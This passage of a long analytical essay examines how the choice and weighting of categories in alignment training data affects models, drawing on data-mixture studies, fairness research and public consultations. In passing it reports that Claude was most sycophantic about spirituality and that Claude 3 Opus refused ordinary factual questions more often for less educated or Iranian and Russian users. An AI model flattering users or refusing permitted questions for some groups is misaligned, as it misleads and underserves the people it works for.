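| Natural proportions | 43.7 | 43.6 | 54.3 | 54.1 |
| RegMix | 49.6 | 44.9 | 56.3 | 54.7 |
| OLMix | 48.6 | 43.5 | 55.0 | 55.0 |
| LinMix | 51.0 | 51.1 | 56.8 | 61.5 |

With the finer list, RegMix and OLMix lost about five points on ARC, a set of science questions, while LinMix gained almost five on HellaSwag. RegMix and OLMix train their small trial models on random mixtures. With 288 categories, these mixtures had to stay close to the natural proportions to avoid using more text than some categories contained, so the trial models were too similar to reveal much. LinMix either leaves a category out or includes as much of it as allowed, with at most one exception per mixture, which makes each category's effect easier to see.

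The comparison is imperfect because the longer list includes only the 288 largest of the 576 pairs, which leaves out 6 percent of the text, all from rare combinations. The optimizers also had 1,024 trial models for the longer list and 512 smaller ones for the shorter. Baniecki and colleagues trained each final model only once. But the two models with natural proportions were trained on almost the same text and scored within 0.2 points of each other, so gaps of five points are unlikely to be chance.

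Ge and colleagues varied the number of clusters while drawing equally from each, which is closer to what a developer does by splitting categories. They trained models to match images with captions on the same 3.8 million pairs and averaged the scores from 38 tests. Equal draws from 10, 20, 50, 100 and 150 clusters gave average scores of 0.146, 0.145, 0.153, 0.139 and 0.143. The best score is 10 percent higher than the worst, but the scores show no trend, and much of the variation may be noise. With text, they usually found that a number in the middle of the range worked best, but that number differed widely between collections. Min and colleagues tried 12 to 48 clusters for web pages and got the best average with 36.

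The largest practical example of capping the number of examples per category also comes from images. In 2023, researchers at Meta published MetaCLIP, an attempt to reconstruct the undisclosed training data of CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching images with text. They compiled 500,000 concepts from the dictionary database WordNet and Wikipedia, searched captions for each one, and kept at most about 20,000 matching image-caption pairs per concept. Most concepts had far fewer matches, so the cap mainly removed pairs from the few percent that were very common.

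The cap left about 400 million pairs. A model trained on them correctly classified 70.8 percent of the images in ImageNet, a standard test, compared with 68.3 percent for a CLIP model of the same size. Training on all 1.6 billion pairs without the cap gave a worse result, so the gain came from the rebalancing as well as the better supply of data. But the team changed the cap and not the concepts, so this is evidence about how much weight to give each concept more than about which concepts to choose. A caption that mentions several concepts also has several chances to be kept, which favors busy captions such as "a Buddhist temple in Kyoto in autumn".

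Meta CLIP 2, a successor published in 2025, extended the method from English to more than 300 languages. It uses a separate list of concepts for each language, because the same string of letters can mean different things in different languages. It also uses a separate cap for each language, because a limit of 20,000 that thins out common English concepts would leave nearly everything in a small language untouched. It sets each cap so that rare concepts have about the same share as in English.

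The largest multilingual model scored 81.3 percent on ImageNet, compared with 80.5 percent for an English-only version. Smaller models didn't get this benefit, and the multilingual model also saw more training pairs, so the gain can't all be credited to the new lists. In alignment data, a single cap may suit the largest group in a pool but have almost no effect within the others.

### What the benchmark rewards

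Chen and colleagues write the search for the best weights as

k* = argmin L_val(θ(k))

where k is the list of category weights, θ(k) is the model trained with those weights, and L_val is its loss on a validation set, a collection of text or questions kept aside for testing. The partition determines what each entry in k controls. The validation set determines which values are best, so a new test can change the "best" weights even if the data and the categories stay the same.

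WebOrganizer shows the size of this effect. The weights chosen for MMLU greatly increased the share of science and technology, followed by history and health, and favored academic writing. The weights chosen for HellaSwag increased the share of home and hobbies, fashion and beauty, and tutorials. Neither the MMLU mixture nor the HellaSwag mixture is right for a general assistant.

With 24 topics, Baniecki and colleagues chose a mixture for HellaSwag that used only eight of them, including health, food, games and social life. It contained no pages on religion or politics, and the model still beat the one trained on natural proportions. HellaSwag has few questions about either subject, so leaving them out did no harm on that test, but the result doesn't show that a chatbot can do without them.

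Benchmarks can also make some categories look more valuable than they are. When Peng and colleagues raised science from about 6 percent of the training text to roughly a third, the average score rose by 1.57 points. But when they sorted the test questions into the same 12 topics, science was the largest topic in all three general-knowledge tests. They got their best result by increasing science, relationships and health together, and they chose those topics after seeing which ones helped on the same nine tests.

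More surprisingly, giving the relationships topic more weight in a separate experiment raised the average score by 0.88 points and produced the best score on commonsense reasoning. Pages about relationships may teach a model something about how people behave. The tests are multiple-choice, though, so they don't measure whether the model became better at comforting someone.

Pretraining results may also be a poor guide to how much categories matter in alignment. The pretraining experiments change the mix of training data over tens of billions of tokens, while an alignment set may have only a few thousand examples and mostly affects how the model uses what it has already learned. Categories could matter less in alignment if general habits such as politeness carry over from coding to counseling, or they could matter more because a small category may hold nearly all the guidance a model gets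 on its subject. Chen and colleagues report that even within pretraining, good mixtures often transfer poorly to other models, categories and validation sets.

### A direct test

None of these experiments balances one pool of alignment data under two lists of categories and then measures the answers separately for each user need. Ge's team came closest by sampling equally under two lists, but measured only loss. A developer could run the full test with existing methods.

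The test would start with one pool of prompts and one fixed answer for each prompt, so that nothing changes except which examples the model sees. Suppose the developer draws 1,000 prompts from the invented pool under two lists. One has the usual five categories, and the other merges politics, counseling and religion into one. A proportional draw shows what happens without balancing:

| Subject | Five categories | Three categories | Proportional draw |
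|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 333 | 600 |
| Writing | 200 | 333 | 250 |
| Politics | 200 | 156 | 70 |
| Counseling | 200 | 111 | 50 |
| Religion | 200 | 67 | 30 |

The developer would then train the same starting model on each set several times, with a new random draw each time. Without these repeats, the developer couldn't tell whether a difference came from the category list or from which 67 religion prompts were drawn. A real test would need a much larger pool, but the proportions could stay the same.

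The test prompts should come from people who have the needs in question, without using either list of categories to balance them. Believers could judge answers about their own tradition, and counselors could judge answers to people in distress. The developer would report a separate result for each need, as fairness researchers do for each group of people, because an overall average requires another set of weights. If a model improves on religion and gets slightly worse at coding, those weights alone could determine whether its average rises or falls.

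Detecting small effects requires many test prompts. If the share of good answers about religion rose from 70 to 75 percent, the developer would need about 1,250 religion prompts per model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change. Giving both models the same prompts and comparing their answers in pairs would usually reduce that number. Judging so many answers by hand is expensive, which may be partly why researchers prefer loss and multiple-choice tests.

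In this version, the lists change only how many prompts each subject gets. Lists that cut across subjects also change which prompts are drawn within a subject. For example, balancing across six kinds of help gave religion 41 of 1,000 places, and nearly half of those went to social messages. To separate the two effects, the developer would train another model on 41 religion prompts drawn at random, with every other subject's total also matched. If the two models answered equally well, the number of religion prompts would explain the result, and if not, it would matter which believers' requests the model had seen.

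## What does fairness research show about the choice of groups?

Fairness researchers have long studied the effects of dividing people or images into groups and then comparing or balancing the groups. They usually score each group separately. Most of the classic studies are about image classifiers, but several from 2025 and 2026 test language models.

### Failures hidden inside a category

A model can do well on average across a category but badly on part of it. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, named this problem hidden stratification. They examined a model that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.87, meaning it had an 87% chance of rating a random X-ray with the condition above a random one without it. A radiologist who reviewed the errors found that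 many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one.

The model had apparently learned to recognize the treatment, a drain, which was visible in 80 percent of the collapsed lungs in the test set. It did worst on patients without a drain, who are the ones in danger and most need a correct answer. A second model found 98.1 percent of 643 hip fractures overall but only 91.1 percent of a less common type. That type made up 13 percent of the fractures but about seven of the 12 that the model missed.

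Balancing across named categories doesn't fix this, because it doesn't change the mix within each category. If 25 of the 500 counseling prompts in the invented pool come from people considering suicide, a balanced sample with 200 counseling prompts would contain about ten of theirs. The average score for counseling would mostly reflect the answers to everyone else.

Oakden-Rayner's team tried three ways of finding hidden groups. Experts can label finer categories in the test data, but they miss whatever they don't think of. Someone can read the model's errors, but may not notice a rare pattern. An algorithm can cluster the test cases and look for clusters with many errors. Clustering worked for the collapsed lungs. In a low-error cluster, 84 percent of the cases had drains, compared with 17 percent in a high-error cluster. On X-rays of bones and joints, clustering barely separated the groups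 the radiologist had identified.

Medical researchers still find such groups. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026), a model correctly classified 89 percent of the men with a high body mass index but detected only about 10 percent of the positive cases among them. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) warns that failures don't always correspond to the information developers have recorded. A chatbot developer who records only the topic of each prompt has the same problem.

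### Fair by sex and by race, but not by both

A model can also look fair on every list a developer checks and still be unfair to people in a combination of categories. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, give an example with four equally common groups, in which a classifier approves only Black men and white women:

| Approved | Black | White | All |
|---|---|---|---|
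| Men | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Women | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| All | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Men and women do equally well, and so do Black and white people, but no Black woman or white man is ever approved.

A training set can have the same flaw. Suppose it has 200 religion prompts and 200 counseling prompts, and that half of the 400 ask for information and half for comfort. Every religion prompt could still be a request for information and every counseling prompt a request for comfort. The set would then have no examples of people looking for comfort in their faith. To find this gap, the developer has to check each combination of subject and kind of help, because the separate totals are even.

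The number of combinations grows quickly as attributes are added. With d attributes that a rule can either use or ignore, there are 2^d ways to choose which ones define a group. Kearns and colleagues mention that Facebook's hate speech policy protected combinations of eight attributes, which makes 2^8, or 256, without counting particular religions or nationalities separately. In the invented pool, adding ten languages and three levels of difficulty to the 30 combinations of subject and kind of help would make 900, with an average of about 11 prompts each. A balanced draw of 1,000 could take only one prompt from most of them, and many would be empty.

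Auditing many groups takes less data than balancing them, because one example can count toward many overlapping groups. Kearns and colleagues note that estimating the rates for all 2^d groups to within ε takes on the order of d/ε² examples. They also prove that searching through the groups is equivalent to a learning problem that is computationally hard in the worst case, although standard methods worked on a real dataset with 18 protected attributes.

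A classifier that makes mistakes cannot be fair to every possible group, because it is unfair to the group made up of exactly the people it gets wrong. Someone therefore has to decide which groups count, just as someone has to write the list of categories for balanced sampling.

Recent audits of language models have examined combinations of attributes. *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026) tested ten models and found that their fairness rankings changed depending on which attributes were included. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb, 2026) found uneven outcomes across combined groups, even in some cases where the measured disparity was low.

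However, many audits probably overcount these problems. Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) explain why in *LLM GerryMandering*, using the example of a model that rates how anxious and depressed various people are. Suppose it rates women three points higher than men on anxiety, and Muslims four points higher than Hindus on depression. If the two effects add up, a Muslim woman's ratings are five points from a Hindu man's, since √(3² + 4²) = 5. That is farther than either effect alone, so the usual test reports a special bias against Muslim women, even though there is no bias beyond the two separate effects.

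They therefore compare each combination with the sum of its separate effects. On synthetic data without real interactions, the usual test flagged an average of 66.1 of 738 combinations, and theirs flagged 0.09. They then had 13 open models answer questions about 10,000 invented Indian people with six identity attributes. The usual criterion, with a better statistical test, flagged about 52 of the 738 pairs per model, and theirs flagged about 22. Only about nine pairs were on both lists, so the usual criterion also missed real interactions. The new method still raised at least one false alarm in 20 percent of the synthetic datasets when answers were rounded to a questionnaire scale.

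If the same is true of requests, most combinations don't need their own category. A developer could predict how well a model answers grieving believers from its separate results on religion and counseling and add a category only if the actual answers are clearly worse than predicted.

### Equal counts and leftover bias

Even when a developer knows the right groups, including equal numbers from each may not remove a bias. *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) studied two image collections, COCO, which labels objects, and imSitu, which labels actions. In imSitu, women appeared cooking twice as often as men, and trained models exaggerated this difference, predicting cooking three times as often for women as for men.

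To measure such exaggeration, they trained a second model to guess whether a picture showed a man or a woman from the first model's predictions alone. They compared its success with guesses from the correct labels after adding enough random errors to match the first model's accuracy. The difference is the bias amplification:

| Collection | Men | Women | Gender guessed from predictions | Gender guessed from labels with random errors | Amplification |
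|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, original | 16,225 | 6,601 | 70.5% | 60.5% | 9.9 |
| COCO, balanced | 3,078 | 3,078 | 63.2% | 52.9% | 10.4 |
| imSitu, original | 14,199 | 10,102 | 76.9% | 56.5% | 20.5 |
| imSitu, balanced | 7,342 | 7,342 | 74.8% | 53.2% | 21.6 |

Balancing made each label about equally common for men and women. This made gender harder to guess, noticeably so in COCO, but the models still revealed more about gender than the labels could explain, by as wide a margin as before. The models were also less accurate, partly because balancing had discarded so many pictures.

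Wang and colleagues suggest that the models relied on things nobody had labeled. Children, for example, appear more often in pictures of women. If children tend to appear in cooking scenes, a model can associate them with cooking and then predict cooking too often for women, even when equal numbers of men and women cook in the training data. Training the model to hide gender in its internal representation worked much better than balancing the data. It cut amplification by more than half and lowered accuracy, measured by F1, by one or two points.

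Prompts can carry similar associations. Suppose a developer collects equal numbers of prompts about Christianity and Islam, but most of the prompts about Christianity are about holidays and most of those about Islam are about terrorism. A model trained on them could still learn to bring up terrorism when a user mentions Ramadan.

*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) reports a more encouraging result. It uses four standard datasets in which a misleading clue goes along with the right answer. In one, most water birds appear in front of water, so a model can do well by looking at the background. A group is a combination of answer and clue, such as a water bird on land, and the score is the model's accuracy on its worst group.

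Without balancing, that accuracy averaged 73.5 percent. Cutting every group down to the size of the smallest raised it to 78.8 percent. Group DRO, a more complex method that keeps shifting weight toward the groups with the highest error, reached 80.5 percent, but all of its advantage came from one dataset. On the other three, simple balancing averaged 82.2 percent and group DRO 81.3 percent. Simple balancing also trained about seven times as fast, because it discarded most of the data. In the bird dataset, the smallest group had 56 pictures, so balanced training used only 224 of the 4,795 available.

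The choice of groups mattered more than the choice of method. When the researchers cut the data to equal numbers of each answer without accounting for the misleading clue, the worst group's accuracy was 69.6 percent, lower than with no balancing. Group labels were most valuable for deciding which trained model to keep. Without them at that stage, the worst group's accuracy dropped by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. A developer who can't afford to label a whole pool carefully may therefore get much of the benefit from labeling a test set.

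The two studies are compatible because their conditions differed. Idrissi and colleagues knew the main misleading clue in each dataset and measured accuracy for the same groups they had balanced. Wang's team had many labels, an unknown number of misleading clues, and a measure that detects stereotyped errors. A pool of user requests is more like the case Wang's team studied.

### Balancing the wrong groups

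Developers often choose groups because the model does worse on one of them, but balancing those groups in the training data can fail to close the gap. One chest X-ray model was less accurate for one sex, and balancing the sexes in its training data didn't help. Other researchers later found that chest drains and heart-monitor wires appeared at different rates in men's and women's X-rays, and that the model was using them to make predictions. When the researchers balanced the test data for these devices, the gap disappeared.

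Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, turned this case into a controlled experiment with four datasets. In the X-ray version, the model looks for fluid around the lungs. A pacemaker correctly signals the diagnosis in 95 percent of the training pictures of one sex and 80 percent of the other, but tells the model nothing in the test. The first four rows of this table show how each way of balancing changes the training mix. The last gives the accuracy for the worse-off group, averaged over the four datasets and two methods of reweighting:

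| Part of the training data | No balancing | By sex | By pacemaker and diagnosis | By all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sex, clue correct | 47.5% | 47.5% | 27.1% | 25% |
| First sex, clue wrong | 2.5% | 2.5% | 10% | 25% |
| Second sex, clue correct | 40% | 40% | 22.9% | 25% |
| Second sex, clue wrong | 10% | 10% | 40% | 25% |
| Accuracy for the worse-off group | 70.5% | 69.4% | 77.9% | 79.2% |

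Balancing by sex doesn't change the training mix, because the sexes are already equal in number, so the misleading clue remains just as common. Balancing by pacemaker and diagnosis makes the clue useless, which also narrows the gap between the sexes. Across the datasets, a grouping did better the closer it could bring the training mix to the test mix, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.97.

The small drop from 70.5 to 69.4 percent could be noise. But balancing by the group with the visible gap hurt overall performance in 10 of 16 experiments, and balancing by random groups usually hurt it too. The experiments used deliberately simple situations with one known cause, so results on real data may be less predictable.

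Alloula and colleagues also report that finer groups did no significant harm. Most of these tests are consistent with the arithmetic of splitting categories, because they split every group in half, so each original group kept its share. In a test on online comments, they split mentions of gender into male and other. Under equal weights, this should have raised the share of comments mentioning gender from a half to two thirds, but performance hardly changed. That is mildly reassuring about small splits, at least for a model that only has to label comments as toxic or not.

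The main lesson for alignment data is that a low score on a topic doesn't prove that the model needs more prompts on it. For example, Anthropic found that Claude was most sycophantic about spirituality. More spirituality prompts may help if the subject itself is the cause. But if Claude gives in whenever a user sounds emotionally invested, examples from every subject of disagreeing kindly might help more.

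### The same label in different datasets

Balancing also assumes that a label means the same thing wherever it appears. Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, tested this with four collections of photographs that sort faces into Black, White, East Asian and South Asian. They trained a classifier on each collection and had all four classifiers label the same faces. Each classifier matched its own collection's labels 81 to 93 percent of the time, but matched the other collections' labels only 72 to 81 percent.

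Agreement among the four, measured by a version of kappa for several labelers, averaged 0.78 for faces labeled Black, 0.73 for East Asian, 0.65 for South Asian and 0.62 for White. The differences were larger across the eight ethnic groups whose pictures Khan and Fu collected. Agreement was 0.96 for Koreans and 0.94 for Icelanders, but 0.58 for Ethiopians, 0.47 for Filipinos and 0.35 for the Baloch of western South Asia. These figures are rough because each group had only 27 to 49 faces.

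Khan and Fu tested whether the collections simply contain different kinds of faces by splitting each collection into thirds and training a classifier on each third. Classifiers from the same collection agreed with one another slightly more than classifiers from different collections did, despite having much less data. Khan and Fu conclude that the collections were labeled according to different rules. Some of the difference in agreement could also come from photographs in the same collection looking alike.

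They also argue that high agreement can be a bad sign. The collections may agree about who is Black because they all contain a narrow range of Black faces, which would explain the disagreement over Ethiopians. Similarly, two classifiers might agree almost perfectly on a set of religion prompts if nearly all the prompts mention churches or prayer, but disagree about a question on offerings to ancestors at New Year. A high agreement score would conceal this problem, which makes it different from ordinary classifier error on rare categories.

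### Topics and people

Unlike race or sex, request categories group what people ask, not the people themselves. The same woman may ask about Python on Monday and her divorce on Friday. A model that is bad at counseling fails many people some of the time, whereas a face recognition system that is bad at recognizing Black women repeatedly fails the same people. Arguments for treating people equally therefore don't justify giving topics equal shares of the data. Including fewer coding examples wrongs nobody unless the people who need help with code get worse answers.

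Still, a topic can be a proxy for a community. Most people who ask how to tie a Sikh turban are probably Sikhs or close to someone who is. Religious questions also stood out in some countries' ChatGPT use but not in others'. The link is weaker for gender. *How People Use ChatGPT* compared the topics men and women raised in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and found no differences that remained significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

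In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) tested the link between topics and groups more directly. They took real conversations from PRISM and Community Alignment, whose participants had described themselves, and added a question at the end, such as what salary to ask for or whether to see a doctor. They compared three open models' answers across groups of users and across topics.

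Differences between groups were often statistically significant but small. The largest gap in average recommended salary was $571, and on yes-or-no questions at most 2.5 answers out of 50 differed. Recommended salaries differed by as much as $20,000 between individual conversations, though that comparison is a little unfair because extremes always differ more than averages. In a regression, the topic of the earlier conversation also predicted the advice better than the user's group did. For example, an earlier conversation about job hunting or travel could change the recommended salary.

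The models probably weren't working out who the user was. A stronger model, Kimi K2.6, tried to guess seven user traits from the PRISM conversations. It did better than always guessing the most common answer on only two of them, gender and English proficiency. Neplenbroek and colleagues conclude that topics act to some extent as proxies for groups. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) found a similar pattern in AI companions, whose responses varied more with the content of the conversation than with the user's demographics. These studies show that topics affect answers, but neither changed the training data, so they don't show that balancing topics would make answers fairer.

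### Language models tested by user and by task

Breaking results down by task can reveal a bias that is hard to see in the average. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024), in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, had OpenAI's models answer the same requests for users with different names. They found no significant differences in answer quality by gender or race. Harmful gender stereotypes appeared in fewer than 0.1 percent of pairs of answers overall, but in more than 2 percent when an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, wrote stories. The 66 tasks they examined covered only about a third of prompts, so a stereotype confined to another task could have gone unnoticed.

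Sometimes a model treats a group worse only on particular topics. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, put short biographies of users before factual questions. Claude 3 Opus refused almost 11 percent of questions when the biography described a less educated non-native speaker of English, compared with 3.6 percent when there was no biography. For less educated users from Iran or Russia, it refused some questions about subjects such as Judaism, nuclear power and women's health that it answered for others. The biographies were exaggerated and the models are now old, but the pattern is a real case of fairness gerrymandering, which a check by topic alone or by country alone could have missed.

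Gaps between languages and cultures can be much larger than those Neplenbroek's team found between groups of users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a study in which models correctly answered 79 percent of questions about everyday culture in the United States and 12 percent of those about Ethiopia. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered 90.4 percent of news questions correctly on average but only 82.0 percent in Hindi, though harder questions may explain some of that gap. Answers also vary with users' fluency. *Lost in Translation* (2026) found that people who wrote English prompts with weaker organization or vocabulary got answers with the same weaknesses, though with few grammatical errors. A category list based only on subject would miss these differences.

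The people who judge the answers also affect the trained model. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) compared models trained on ratings from different groups. Models trained on women's ratings produced less toxic answers than those trained on men's, and models trained on liberals' ratings scored higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives'. The effects were small but consistent across seven model architectures. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) found that reward models, which score answers during training, consistently favored the opinions of some groups over others. A developer could give every religion an equal number of prompts and still train the model on one group's judgments of what makes a good answer about each religion.

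## How should the weights be set, and how can a list be tested?

A developer could weight all categories equally, or weight each one by how often people make that kind of request, how much damage a bad answer does, how much the model learns from the examples, or what the public wants.

### Weighting by use

Proportional weights treat every request alike. If 60 percent of requests are about coding, better coding answers help with 60 percent of requests, and nobody at the company has to decide whether coding matters more than prayer. Editing the category list also leaves each request's weight unchanged.

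But the proportions have to come from some pool of conversations, and pools differ. Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, had a language model label English conversations from three public collections. WildChat comes from free chatbots, LMSYS from a demonstration site and a site for comparing models, and ShareGPT from users who published their own chats. People asked for advice in 29 percent of the WildChat and LMSYS conversations but in 57 percent of the ShareGPT ones. Arts and entertainment came up in 62 percent of WildChat conversations and 36 percent of LMSYS ones.

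A company with its own logs avoids part of this problem, but those logs cover only what people already bring to its model. If the model handles grief badly, people may stop mentioning grief, and proportional weights would then give the subject even less training data.

### Equal weights for every category

Equal weights suit a developer who cares most about the worst-served need. Suppose answers in every category start out equally good and improve at the same rate as the developer adds examples. Moving examples from one category to another would then leave the first worse than the rest, so equal shares make the worst category as good as it can be. Equal weights also require no estimates of use, harm or benefit, which could be wrong.

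Both arguments start from a fixed list of categories. If someone splits religion into three categories, equal weighting protects three worst-served needs instead of one. Models also improve faster in some categories than in others. A model may learn to answer a greeting from a few examples but may need more than several hundred for counseling.

### Weighting by the harm of a bad answer

A developer who wants to prevent as much harm as possible could give each category a weight of

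number of prompts × share of bad answers × severity of a bad answer

Suppose that in the invented pool, 4 percent of coding answers, 10 percent of writing answers and half of the answers in the other three categories are bad. The developer rates the severity of a bad answer as 1 for coding and writing, 3 for politics and religion, and 10 for counseling. Counseling then gets 56 percent of the draws, politics 23 percent, religion 10 percent, and coding and writing between 5 and 6 percent each. Splitting a category doesn't change its total share of the draws as long as its parts keep the same ratings and error rates, because the rule adds up harm prompt by prompt.

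Unlike weights based on use or equal weights, these weights put more examples where failures matter. But the severity ratings are guesses, and they have a large effect. If the developer rates counseling 5 instead of 10, its share drops from 56 to 39 percent. I see no obvious way to decide how much worse bad advice in a crisis is than a bug in someone's code. More examples also may not fix the failures if those failures come from a general habit, such as agreeing with the user.

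### Weighting by measured benefit

Weighting by benefit comes closest to the purpose of training. The developer moves examples between categories until one more example would be worth the same everywhere:

v_c · Q_c′(n_c) is equal for every category c

Here Q_c(n_c) is the quality of the model's answers in category c after training on n_c examples, Q_c′ is the gain from one more example, and v_c is the value of an improvement in that category. A category where quality improves quickly and then levels off gets few examples, however popular it is.

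Experiments can estimate Q_c′, but they can't supply v_c. When researchers optimize a pretraining mixture, their choice of benchmark sets these values. Suh and Chang's work shows how strongly the target can affect sampling. Suh and Chang trained user models, which imitate people typing to chatbots, and wanted each one to predict the messages in a chosen collection. A classifier estimated the probability s that a conversation from elsewhere belonged to that collection, and they sampled conversations in proportion to s/(1 − s). A conversation with s = 0.8 was therefore 16 times as likely to be drawn as one with s = 0.2.

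The selected conversations beat an equal number of random ones for all seven target collections, and for three collections they beat twice as many. This is good evidence that selection works once someone has picked a target. But it doesn't help the developer of a general assistant find the right mix of religion, coding and counseling, because the target collection would already need to have that mix.

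### Neyman allocation

Survey statisticians have a well-known rule for dividing a sample among groups. Neyman (1934), in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, gave his name to it. The rule draws from each group in proportion to its size times its spread:

share of c = N_c · S_c / (sum of N_k · S_k over all categories k)

N_c is the number of prompts in the category, and S_c is the standard deviation of whatever the survey measures. If the developer is measuring whether answers are good, and a share p of them are, then S_c = √(p(1 − p)). The error rates above give spreads of about 0.2 for coding, 0.3 for writing and 0.5 for the rest:

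| Category | Prompts | Spread | Size × spread | Share of draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 6,000 | 0.2 | 1,200 | 44.4% |
| Writing | 2,500 | 0.3 | 750 | 27.8% |
| Politics | 700 | 0.5 | 350 | 13.0% |
| Counseling | 500 | 0.5 | 250 | 9.3% |
| Religion | 300 | 0.5 | 150 | 5.6% |

Suppose religion is split into three traditions of 100 prompts, each with a spread of 0.5. Size times spread is then 50 for each tradition, which still adds up to 150, so religion's share stays at 5.6 percent. If the traditions differ in how many of their prompts get good answers, the total falls a little. With good answers to 20, 50 and 80 percent of prompts, the spreads are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.4, the total is 130, and religion's share falls to 4.9 percent. The first and third traditions are more predictable than religion as a whole, so the survey needs fewer prompts from them.

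*TS-Neyman* (2026) explains that this allocation minimizes the variance of an estimated average for a fixed budget. With 1,000 draws from the invented pool, the estimated overall share of good answers has a standard error of 0.80 percentage points, compared with 0.87 for proportional sampling and 1.01 for balanced sampling. For religion alone, though, balanced sampling is more precise, with a standard error of about 2 points instead of 6.

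None of this shows which examples a model should train on. If the model answered every religion prompt equally badly, the spread would be zero, and Neyman allocation would draw no religion prompts. That makes sense for a survey, where one prompt would reveal the quality of all the others, but it would be a bad way to choose training data. Zero spread can happen in practice. In one dataset in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026), human judgments didn't vary within the five groups of items with the lowest automatic scores.

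The developer also has to choose how much each category matters, because the rule doesn't settle this. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* gives a more general version that replaces group size with a target weight. If all five categories count equally in the average, religion gets 25 percent of the draws. If religion is then split into three traditions and all seven categories count equally, the three traditions together get 50 percent. Weighting by size protected against the effect of such splits, and the developer loses that protection by weighting categories equally.

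The spreads are also hard to estimate. A pilot of ten writing prompts has about a one in three chance of producing only good answers. The developer would then estimate the spread as zero and draw no more writing prompts. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites a finding by Cai and Rafi that noise from a small pilot can make Neyman allocation less efficient than balanced allocation.

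With decent estimates, the gains for testing are moderate. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) grouped test questions by how much a stand-in model's answers varied in meaning. Equal allocation reduced the mean squared error to 90.9 percent of its value under simple random sampling, proportional allocation to 91.4 percent, and approximate Neyman allocation to 83.7 percent. A developer could sensibly use Neyman allocation to estimate an overall test score and a different rule for the training set.

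### What the public has decided so far

Someone has to supply the values in all these rules, and there is a good argument for asking the people the model will affect. They know about needs that the developer's staff may never have had, and they may accept a result they dislike if the process was fair. Companies have run several such consultations, but mostly about how a model should answer.

The best documented example is a project by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that the project recruited 1,002 American adults, who submitted 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) gives the invitation as "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!"

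An algorithm divided the voters into two groups with different opinions. The researchers scored each statement by multiplying the estimated rates of agreement in the two groups. A statement with 90 percent support in one group and 80 percent in the other would score 0.72, just below the effective cutoff of 0.723. Similar statements cause the same problem as duplicate categories, since an idea can gain weight just because several people submitted it. The researchers therefore had three people judge which statements were alike, and merged those.

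Huang and colleagues then trained one model on the public's rules and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same, including the mix of prompts. The model trained on the public's rules showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test and did about equally well at mathematics and language. Using the same prompts isolated the effect of the rules, but it also meant that the public had no influence on the training prompts. One public rule was that answers should suit people with disabilities, and that rule could have affected training only on prompts where it was relevant. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that prompts tailored to the public's rules might have worked better.

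For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank answers instead of writing general rules. Each person ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts. OpenAI compared these rankings with those of a model applying its Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI's models should behave. People agreed with the model about 80 percent of the time and disagreed most on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposals and rejected or postponed others.

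*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) lists OpenAI's choice of prompts as a limitation because it shaped the feedback. The synthetic prompts came from scenarios based on twelve principles in the Model Spec, such as expressing uncertainty and being empathetic, so those principles worked as a category list. Participants could say what mattered within a prompt by writing criteria for a good answer, but they couldn't ask for more prompts about a topic such as religion. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to include relevant Islamic context, while another was to leave out religious commentary unless the user wanted it.

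A pilot in June 2023 came closer to letting the public set priorities between subjects. OpenAI's *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* describes how the Collective Intelligence Project helped members of the American public produce a ranked list of AI risks, meant to inform model tests and release decisions. The published accounts of these exercises don't describe participants choosing categories of training prompts or setting the categories' weights. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is still investing in collective alignment, so later exercises could ask participants to do so.

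The theory has a similar gap. The survey by Halpern and colleagues covers many ways to combine people's judgments of answers, but the training objectives it describes average over a distribution of prompts that somebody has already chosen.

Asking the public for weights directly would be difficult because people's allocations change with the list they see, as the financial aid experiment at Wesleyan University showed. An organizer could reduce this problem by showing different lists to different participants and reporting the weight per prompt as well as the total for each category.

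Example prompts would help too. Jung and colleagues built a tool that lets people choose and weight categories to produce their own ranking of models, and tried it with ten people who had experience with AI. One participant thought a broad category was relevant until opening its subcategories. Jung and colleagues warn that users may choose weights that reflect narrow goals or an incomplete understanding. In their tool, those choices affect only the user's own ranking, whereas weights for training data would affect everyone who uses the model.

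### Recomputing the weights under other lists

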